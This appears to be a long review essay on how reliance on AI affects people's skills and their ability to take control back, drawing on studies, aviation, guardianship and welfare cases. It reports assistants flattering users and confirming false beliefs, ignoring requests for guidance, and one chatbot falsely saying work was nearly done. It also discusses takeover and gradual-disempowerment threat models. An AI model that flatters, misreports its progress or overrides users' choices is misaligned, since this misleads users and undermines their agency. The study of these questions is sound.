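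The effect of AI help also depends a lot on how people would otherwise have learned, so the same assistant could help someone with no teacher but hold back someone with a good one. Liu's comparison group saw a worked solution after every mistake, so a chatbot that gave solutions had little to add. A new customer service agent, by contrast, might have needed months without AI to learn what experienced colleagues say to angry customers.

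Novices gained most from the customer service assistant, but novices at Trio learned less, so being a novice doesn't by itself determine whether AI help strengthens or weakens someone's abilities. Novices risk failing to learn a skill, which can happen in an afternoon, whereas experts risk losing one they have practised for years. The evidence that experts lose skills is much weaker, and most of it comes from nineteen endoscopists.

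People also seem to retain a skill more easily when they have to keep using it. Go players compete without help, and customer service agents remain responsible for every chat. Maier's participants knew a test was coming. This can't be the whole explanation, because students taking college placement tests have good reason to learn, and Rismanchian and colleagues still found worse results on word problems.

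Machine management mostly gives people less chance to keep their skills than these cases did. The couple with the mortgage might stay in practice if their system explained its recommendation and they made each decision. If it acts for them, they neither decide nor see what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so they lack the conditions that seem to protect the skills of customer service agents and Go players. However, these studies all concern advice or help with a task, and none tests what happens to people's skills when a system manages their affairs or forbids some of their choices.

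Newer tools may also remove some of the practice that older ones left in place. Most of these experiments used chatbots, so people had to describe a problem before getting help. Shen and Tamkin noticed participants rereading the instructions and rewriting their questions, which may have taught them something. They expect larger losses with agents that do the work without anyone having to write a question.

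People can't always tell what they have failed to learn. Maier and colleagues note that students who used the open chatbot in Bastani's experiment didn't recognise how much worse they would do on the exam. In the disc game, people who had received AI advice rated their unaided play as more successful than the comparison group rated theirs, although they didn't play reliably better. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study judged their learning somewhat more accurately, since those who worked without AI both reported learning more and actually learned more.

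### Years of use, and recovery

Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after they lost access to the AI, following a session of about 15 minutes. They say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use, so it would be wrong to multiply their 6 points by a year of working days.

A small example shows why. Suppose a learner begins with no skill, and each practice session closes 10% of the distance between her and full mastery. Someone who gets many answers from an AI learns half as fast, closing 5%. After $n$ sessions, the gap between them is

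$$0.95^n - 0.90^n .$$

With these invented learning rates, the gap in mastery between the two learners is 18 points after five sessions and peaks at about 26 after thirteen or fourteen. It then narrows to 17 points after thirty sessions and 7 after fifty, because the slower learner catches up. If she copies every answer and learns nothing, the gap grows until the other learner has mastered the skill, and never closes. An experiment with one session can't distinguish a delay in learning from a permanent loss.

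Longer studies give mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI showed a lasting loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which people checked claims with AI over several weeks. Their accuracy before getting help in each session didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims right after using the AI fell from week to week. The undergraduates who used AI to study for an essay kept their gains for a week. Many of the customer service agents had used their assistant for months, but the outages show only that their gains survived temporary interruptions. These studies involved different tasks and kinds of help, so their results don't form a trend over time.

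None of these studies shows how quickly people recover a skill once they start practising again, which matters a great deal for dependence. Someone who needs three years to relearn a skill may be stuck with a bad provider, while someone who needs a week can still leave, even if both would have scored equally badly on the day they lost the system.

A trial could measure how AI help affects what people can do alone by giving them different kinds of help for a year, taking it away from everyone, and testing them immediately and again after several weeks of unaided practice. It should include both experts and beginners, because they may recover very differently. An endoscopist whose attention has slipped can draw on thousands of earlier procedures, whereas a trainee who has always had AI help would be learning to find adenomas alone for the first time.

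## Do users and developers choose dependence?

Most people with access to the AI in Liu's second experiment used it mainly to get answers. If that is typical, assistants that preserve users' abilities may lose customers to ones that simply do the work.

People might choose an answer over a lesson even if they value their abilities. Suppose a lesson takes 40 minutes longer than an answer and saves 100 minutes over the following year. Someone who discounted later savings as heavily as Gillingham's car buyers would value those 100 minutes at 16 to 39 minutes now, so she would take the answer. A patient person would choose the lesson, but only if she could tell in advance that it would work. Developers have a similar problem, because they can measure what a user thinks of a reply today far more easily than what she will be able to do next year.

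### What people ask Claude to do

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on so short a scale.

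Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They looked for conversations that could have any of these effects:

| What the AI could distort | A severe case | Most common mechanism | Usual course of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | Flattering agreement | Gets worse |
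| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Verdicts on people's character | Stays about the same |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Complete scripts for the user to send or follow | Stays about the same |

The most common severe kind was potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI systems managed people's private lives.

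These rates measure the potential for disempowerment rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the AI to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what she understands about her own illness. The doctor could disempower her, but whether he does depends on whether he acts in what she considers her best interests. A single conversation seldom shows what a user values or what she does afterwards. For example, a user who copies out an apology to her sister that an AI wrote for her may have found exactly the words she wanted.

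Some users did reveal what happened. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720), they had apparently adopted false beliefs with the AI's help, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In another 0.018% (about 270), users appeared to have acted against their own values. They typically regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, and some said "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

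Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values. For example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still tell where she is and go where she wants.

That is sensible in the example of the stars, but it leaves out much of what makes dependence harmful. If the provider triples its fee, the couple who handed over their accounts might fully understand their position and know what they want, yet have no acceptable way to leave. Low rates of disempowerment in Sharma's sense are therefore weak evidence that few people are becoming dependent.

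The study records reliance separately, as something that might make disempowerment more likely. In the severe cases, people asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with at least moderate reliance came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. The AI may have displaced their friends and family, or they may have turned to it because they had nobody else.

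### Approval and what it rewards

Most of these users got what they asked for. In conversations that could distort value judgements, nearly all users sought the AI's verdict, and few argued with it.

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least moderate potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average, across topics. Approval was also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice or judgement in ways they regretted. Developers can therefore detect harm from ratings only when users notice it, and a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to give a low rating.

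These ratings don't prove that people prefer being disempowered. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more restrained reply. People who confide in a chatbot may also rate more generously than people who want a fact checked.

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential rose over 2025, particularly around June, though it stayed below 10%. People brought up more personal topics, but the share also rose within the riskiest topics. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation.

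A change in who leaves ratings could produce a similar trend. Suppose that 5 of every 100 ratings concern a troubling conversation and 50 are complaints about plain mistakes. If better models halve the complaints, the troubling share rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though the number of troubling conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues consider such an explanation plausible and don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

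High approval matters because developers commonly train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will prefer, and then train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. If people like being agreed with and told what to do, the assistant can learn to do both, even if nobody at the company wants users to become dependent.

Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over. They generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from samples of increasing size. Suppose half of the possible replies take over. A preference model that always scored such replies lower than the others would select one only if every reply in the sample took over, which for a sample of four happens $0.5^4 \approx 6\%$ of the time. A preference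 model that scored both kinds alike would select a reply that takes over half the time, whatever the sample size.

The real preference model showed almost no tendency to favour or penalise responses that foster dependence. This is evidence against the claim that standard training pushes assistants strongly towards fostering dependence. Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of users' liking for such responses. But a preference model with no such tendency would not counteract any other pressure towards assistants that take over users' choices, such as competition for users.

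The test also depends on a debatable standard. The AI that graded the replies counted a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering, and preferred replies that declined, asked for consent or turned the question back to the user. But a woman who asks whether she was wrong to read her daughter's diary may want an honest opinion and be able to disagree with it. The grader also sometimes rated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained to score well with that grader might learn to keep directing people's choices and add a disclaimer.

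### How assistants behaved in 2025

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured what assistants do when a user's agency is at stake. It tested 25 models on six behaviours, using 500 AI-written user messages for each. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply by starting at 10 points and deducting points for listed faults.

In one test, a student asks why a measure of her statistical model's fit keeps falling as she adds variables, and she wants help working it out without a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that she add random variables to a small data set and watch what happened, and it kept all 10 points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the reason and scored zero because its deductions came to 18 points.

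| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting an odd priority, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim the user hasn't asked about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a decision such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
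| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

The learning result is the most relevant to whether people choose dependence. The simulated users asked for guidance instead of an answer, but the typical reply explained everything and then stated the answer. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 62%, and GPT-5 scored 43%. At least in 2025, asking an ordinary assistant for guidance often didn't stop it from giving the answer, so people who wanted to keep their skills didn't entirely choose their dependence.

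Developers differed widely. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 60%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. But on avoiding value manipulation, Anthropic's models had the lowest average (25%), and xAI's did much better (52%). Sturgeon and colleagues note that xAI's Grok models did well where supporting agency mostly means following instructions, and worst where it means pushing back. Anthropic's models look more like a cautious guardian, who leaves decisions to the user but tries to talk her out of eccentric priorities. An average over all six behaviours would hide this difference, and people could reasonably disagree about which assistant respects them more.

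Newer models weren't consistently better. Four of the most recent ones scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while twelve older ones scored below 10%. But on social boundaries, the Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% and the Claude 4 models between 12% and 24%. Developers have since replaced all these models, so these 2025 scores aren't a guide to current assistants.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a leaderboard or a target. Each test is a single exchange, but dependence usually develops over many. People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, a typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between the o3 model's ratings and the average human rating was higher, at 0.58.

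### What developers write down

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, each describing how the company's assistants should behave. Developers often use such documents to generate training data. In its constitution, dated January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat users as intelligent adults.

That principle rules out a good deal of paternalism, but it gives less guidance about dependence. A student who asks for the answer every night for a year is deciding for herself, and an assistant that respects her decision may leave her unable to do the work alone. If it withholds answers, it overrules her. The assistant could ask her at the start whether she wants to learn or just wants the work done, and follow her choice until she changes it. Laukkonen and colleagues would probably call this consented guidance. It only works if the assistant holds back when asked,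 which the models in HumanAgencyBench mostly failed to do.

Written rules don't guarantee how an AI system will behave. Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution* states that the constitution's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. The constitution also states that it doesn't fully fit some of the models Anthropic builds for specialised uses.

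Neither study can show whether models follow the constitution, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested models from 2025 and the conversations Sharma analyzed took place the month before the date on the constitution. Repeating the studies on later models would be a reasonable check, and both teams have published the materials needed. Anyone with access to the models could rerun the benchmark, but only the company that holds the conversations could repeat Sharma's analysis, which is a good reason to let independent evaluators see the results.

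### People who feel more capable

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Their study, which Google funded and partly staffed, followed 51 people, most of them daily chatbot users, in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. The participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work.

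Most said they kept using AI because it had made them more able to shape their own lives. A parent in Singapore who had known nothing about autism services could now judge whether a clinician's expertise was worth paying for. A German flight attendant used AI to teach herself enough to become a DJ.

Their sense of greater agency also outweighed serious failures. One American business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had done so much for her in other ways, including helping her leave a religious cult.

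If people stay with whatever makes them more capable, AI that builds abilities could do well in the market. But Beacock and colleagues measured only how capable people felt, and they warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may reduce long-term ability. The disc game players who had received AI advice were similarly overconfident about playing alone. One of Beacock's participants caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb", though he still valued the help with data analysis.

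The choice of participants also makes the finding less surprising. People who try a chatbot and get nothing from it seldom become daily users, so most people in a study of daily users will think they benefit. These users reported gains in personal agency, but even they generally didn't feel that AI gave them more influence over government, the labour market or the technology itself.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Someone who sends her boyfriend a message that Claude wrote may well feel more capable of handling the relationship, and so give the conversation a thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues would see potential for disempowerment in the same exchange.

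Both studies also suggest that some people are much more likely to defer than others. In Beacock's group, people with unstable lives and little support used AI for more of their problems and reported the largest gains. One woman who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends called her chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister". People who doubted their judgement deferred more to the AI. One of them kept revising her work emails with it, then blamed herself for the wasted time. By contrast, a confident salesman switched to another chatbot when his got stuck. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment, and more signs of actual harm, among users who were vulnerable or treated the AI as an authority.

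The people at greatest risk of dependence may also have the most to gain from help, because they have the fewest alternatives. An assistant that refused to advise them in order to protect their abilities would leave the people who need it most without help. However, people may follow advice that doesn't help them. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but the advice didn't improve their well-being.

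This evidence suggests that people favor AI that makes them feel capable, and that they can't easily tell whether they would still be capable without it. AI that builds users' abilities could compete better if users could see its effect on those abilities. One encouraging example is Maier's trial, in which short notes describing how people had used the assistant reduced requests for answers without forbidding anything.

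### What experts and large companies say

Experts on AI risk worry about dependence, though they rate most other risks as more severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. One of the 24 risks was "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers emotional or practical dependence on AI as well as trusting it where it may do harm, such as in medical emergencies. This risk ranked eighth when experts chose their three greatest concerns for the next five years, but 20th by expected severity.

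Part of the gap may exist because only experts in a field rated the severity of its risks, whereas everyone could choose any of the 24 risks as a top concern. The severity scale may also have favoured sudden disasters. Its highest level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are easier to picture for attacks than for gradual social change. A slow loss of competence would be hard to place on that scale, particularly within five years.

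The experts judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable to most of the risks, but gave the main responsibility for addressing them to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. That seems right for dependence, because developers could measure much that users can't easily find out about their own loss of skill.

Few large companies mention the risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the annual reports and other public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies. Four companies acknowledged a loss of human agency, which in this study includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", and six acknowledged overreliance. Discrimination by AI was acknowledged by 41, and 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The four that acknowledged a loss of human agency were all in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications.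 None of another 100 companies, drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000, mentioned this loss.

A company can manage a risk without writing about it. Of the top 100, 71 reported doing something about AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to show which ones. The sample also leaves out developers that weren't publicly listed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It is more informative about companies that use AI in their own work or products, as 96 of the top 100 do, and these companies decide whether their engineers and analysts keep practising the tasks AI now does for them.

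Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks and on what they are doing about each. They point to a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Dependence would be harder to report than emissions, because a company would first have to measure how well its staff can work without the AI.

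## Could people take control back?

A company whose analysts can no longer work without AI can retrain them if someone still knows how to do the job. Dependence is far worse if nobody can undo it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a community that has fallen below the tipping point doesn't recover even if a regulator withdraws the AI. Goertzel's "AI nanny" would give up power after 200 years, but only to another machine.

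To take back a task, people need both the ability and the authority to do it. A pilot is free to switch off the autopilot but may be out of practice at flying manually, while an adult under legal guardianship may be able to run her own life but have no right to. In government, the officials who could stop a system may also not want to.

### Taking over from a machine

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automating a factory or power station can make the operator's job harder. Designers who think of people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

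When an operator takes over from an automated system, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than the job used to demand, but she probably has less. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects, and the process swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so someone who has watched a machine for years may have become a novice again. She can't easily tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction. She also knows too little about what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this.

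Watching an automated system is hard too. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some managers make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check those decisions one by one. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An official supervising an AI system that set pensions would be in much the same position.

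The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated systems of her day relied on these people's skills, which later operators wouldn't have. The first decades of machine management could therefore look safer than they are, because the supervisors would still remember how to do the work. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies Bainbridge described had persisted even though machines had become faster and more reliable, and that cloud computing had added new ones.

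### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots are a good test case because computers now do much of their routine work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with computerized navigation.

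The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of them ever practised with all the main aids off. Without the autopilot or the display that tells them how to move the controls, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their assigned altitudes on the way to the airport. On autopilot they missed 8% of speeds and 2% of altitudes, but chance could explain the difference.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, they had to use charts and radio beacons to work out where they were and what to do next. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where a pilot who can't land must abandon the approach, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio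 equipment, so they mostly had difficulty planning ahead.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after disabling the system that normally warns pilots about them.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% strayed from their altitude | 81% |
| Heading was wrong | 94% | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
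| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning | 94% |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what it was in time. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few faults.

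Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills by actively following what the computer is doing. But inattentive pilots may simply be worse at navigation. The study also didn't measure the pilots' skills before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. In a real cockpit, a second pilot would have helped.

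A society that wanted to take back control from an AI system would depend heavily on the skills these pilots found difficult. Somebody would have to know what the whole system is doing, recognise which part has failed, and decide what should happen next, which is harder than filling in a benefits form by hand.

### Guardianship as a precedent

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. He compares life under it to a conservatorship, which American judges impose on adults they consider unable to manage their own affairs. People could insist on making their own decisions and get worse results, or they could obey. In his example, a self-driving car refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday because it's raining hard. The car might well be right about the risk. Krook cites insurance data in which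 Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

Krook's main human example is the singer Britney Spears, who spent 13 years under a conservatorship controlled by her father. He uses the case to show how disempowering such care can feel, and he suggests that humanity might also need a long time to recover its skills. But Spears toured the world and performed complicated routines during those years, so she plainly could still do her job. She lacked legal authority, and couldn't choose her own lawyer until the summer of 2021.

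She regained control with help from people outside the arrangement. Fans and journalists drew attention to her case, and a judge had the power to end it. The comparison with an AI that manages everyone is most worrying here, because there might be no outsiders. The nearest substitute would be courts and newspapers that didn't rely on the AI for their information or income.

Nobody has a reliable national figure for how often American guardianships end with the person's rights restored. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret, since many people under guardianship have dementia and won't recover. Those who could manage their own money have trouble proving it while a guardian manages it for them. If a woman's finances are in order, her guardian can take the credit, and if they aren't, he can say she needs him. People under AI management would have the same difficulty, and the AI's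 record would probably be better than a relative's.

Supported decision-making is an alternative to guardianship in which a disabled person chooses people to explain her options and then decides for herself. It resembles AI advice that leaves the decision to the user. The disabled person can also build up a record of her own decisions. The evidence comes mainly from small pilot projects without comparison groups. These show that some people can manage with support, but not how many, or how their decisions compare with a guardian's.

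### Giving control back, and taking it away again

Two experiments in American nursing homes tested what happens when residents get a little more control. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged*, compared two floors of one home. On one floor, an administrator told residents that they were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. On the other floor, the staff took responsibility, watering the plants residents were given and choosing the film night.

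Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93% of the residents with more responsibility had improved, compared with 21% of the others. After 18 months, 15% of the first group and 30% of the second had died. A published correction showed that the difference in deaths was only marginally significant, though researchers often cite it as proof that control saves lives. The study also compared whole floors rather than randomly assigned individuals, so other differences between the floors could have affected the results.

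Richard Schulz ran the other experiment, in which students visited residents for about two months. Some residents decided when visits happened and how long they lasted, some only knew in advance when a visitor would come, and others had visits at unpredictable times or none at all. The residents who chose their visits and those who only knew the schedule both did better than those with unpredictable visits. Predictability may therefore have mattered as much as control, which fits Yudkowsky's view that people benefit from stable rules they can plan around.

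Schulz and Hanusa checked on the residents two to three and a half years after the study, when the students were no longer visiting (*Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, 1978). Those who had benefited had declined sharply, while the other groups had stayed about the same. Each group had only about ten people, so the result is far from certain, but it suggests a risk in giving people control that somebody else can withdraw. Langer and Rodin's residents kept their advantage for 18 months, perhaps because their new responsibilities didn't depend on visitors who would leave.

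These residents had very little control to begin with, and choosing a film night is very different from running a pension system. But the first experiment is encouraging about recovery, because frail people in an institution seem to have benefited within weeks from having more responsibility, without any retraining.

### Officials who could overrule an algorithm

Governments often promise that a human will make the final decision. Poland did this in 2014, when its job centres began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns against surveillance, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Staff had little time to question a result, feared trouble with their supervisors and tended to assume the computer was objective.

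A low rate of overrides doesn't prove that staff had stopped thinking. The algorithm might usually have been right, and a clerk who wanted a different result could have recorded an answer differently instead of overriding the algorithm. But a safeguard provides little protection when people use it so rarely, particularly if overriding the algorithm is riskier for the clerk than accepting its result. Change came from outside the job centres when Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018. The government abandoned the profiling the following year.

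Australia's Robodebt scheme did much more harm before anybody stopped it. From 2015, the government looked for overpaid welfare benefits by taking people's annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year. If a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, the calculation made it look as if she had earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The government sent people like her a debt notice and left them to prove it wrong, often with payslips from years earlier.

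Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averages of this kind couldn't establish a debt. The government continued the scheme and didn't appeal the ruling, a step that would have risked a binding judgment. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. It later agreed to refund or cancel hundreds of thousands of debts. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

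Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and anyone with a payslip could find the mistake, but the scheme still took about four years to end. Officials and ministers had the authority to stop it at any time, and the department could have gone back to the other means it had used to recover debts, but they were unwilling to do so. An AI system that made subtler errors would be harder to challenge, and it would also be harder to stop if the government had dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

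In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement, and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. Rama kept formal responsibility for setting it up and running it, so in principle he could easily take power back. But it was unclear from the announcement who would check Diella's decisions. If officials stopped evaluating bids themselves, the prime minister might still have the right to overrule the system but nobody able to tell him when he should.

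### When governments no longer need people

The courts, lawyers and journalists who ended these schemes had some power over the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could permanently erode this power, even if no AI system tried to seize control.

Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets serve people for two reasons. First, people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Second, governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The researchers think the second reason may matter more, and that it's easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people in this way.

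In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People have money to spend mainly because others pay them to work. If AI does that work instead, the money goes elsewhere unless a government redistributes it, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

Dictators need people too, because soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats them risks a coup. *Rentier states*, which live off something like oil instead of taxes on their citizens, provide some evidence of what happens when rulers need people less. Their citizens tend to take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues contrast them with South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education helped turn autocracies into democracies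 within two generations.

People would lose bargaining power if their government came to depend less on taxing their wages, even if they kept the same legal right to strike. Suppose taxes on wages provide 80% of a government's revenue. If half of all workers go on strike, the government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and taxes on wages only 5%, the same strike costs the government 2.5%.

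People might live well under such a government. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to get even food and shelter because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales similarly distinguishes *incapacitation*, in which people lose the power to build a good life, from *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops, though people like the couple with the mortgage could still enjoy their summers abroad.

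Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If machines take most jobs, a government could tax the companies that own them and pay everyone an income. This would protect people from poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it. Skills could also decline before the machines are ready to take over, if students skip their training because they expect to be replaced.

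### Would people let this happen?

People may not notice their loss of influence or be able to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic growth, lower crime and efficient public services could hide the loss, and that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Even noticing a problem may not be enough to correct it. Nearly all the pilots in the simulator noticed that something was wrong, but many still strayed from their altitude.

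The claim that governments serve people because they need them also has counterexamples. Most rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work or fight. They do this partly because pensioners vote, and partly because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that younger people still have bargaining power and use it on behalf of the old. No country has yet had to look after a population in which hardly anyone's work was needed. Still, the example shows that law and affection can protect people whose work isn't needed, at least while others have the power to insist on it.

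Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that citizens can keep their influence over a government that no longer needs their money, if strong institutions are in place first. But Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on them to staff its ministries, courts and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need its citizens at all.

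Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries that keep people in charge to lose to those that don't. This isn't inevitable, since rich countries banned child labour and stayed rich. The pressure depends on how much human control costs. A country can probably afford to be 1% less productive for a long time, but few would keep people in charge if doing so halved output. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that costlier rules give companies more reason to evade them.

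An AI system that does what people want might still not return control to the public when asked, because it could be following the instructions of a ministry or company that doesn't want to give up power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system obey its designers isn't enough. They suggest, among other things, giving every citizen an AI delegate that would argue for her interests as fast as other machines work. She would gain influence while she had the delegate, but she might depend on it to tell her what the government was doing.

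Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. That is a reason not to treat the worst outcomes as likely. He is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, so his conclusion doesn't refute an argument about people giving it away, but that argument has a similar gap. There are reasons to think people's influence might shrink, but it's much less clear that this influence would shrink to nothing, or that a weakened public could never recover it.

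### Keeping a way back

Taking back control takes time, and some systems allow more time than others. Australia could stop sending debt notices overnight without depriving anyone of income they needed, but a country couldn't switch off the system that pays its pensions unless something else was ready to pay them. Bainbridge makes the same distinction between a plant that operators can shut down at low cost and an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to keep flying. Where a failure would unfold too quickly for people to respond, she recommends a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant.

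The time needed also depends on how many people still know the job. Suppose a pensions agency needs about 12,500 caseworkers to run without AI. If every experienced caseworker can train four more in six months, the workforce grows fivefold in that time. An agency that has kept 500 experienced people needs a year, and one that has kept only 20 needs two years. If it has kept none, people have to work out the job from old manuals. These numbers are invented, and real training would go less smoothly. Still, a small reserve of experts is worth far more than its daily output, as Robbins argues about older practitioners.

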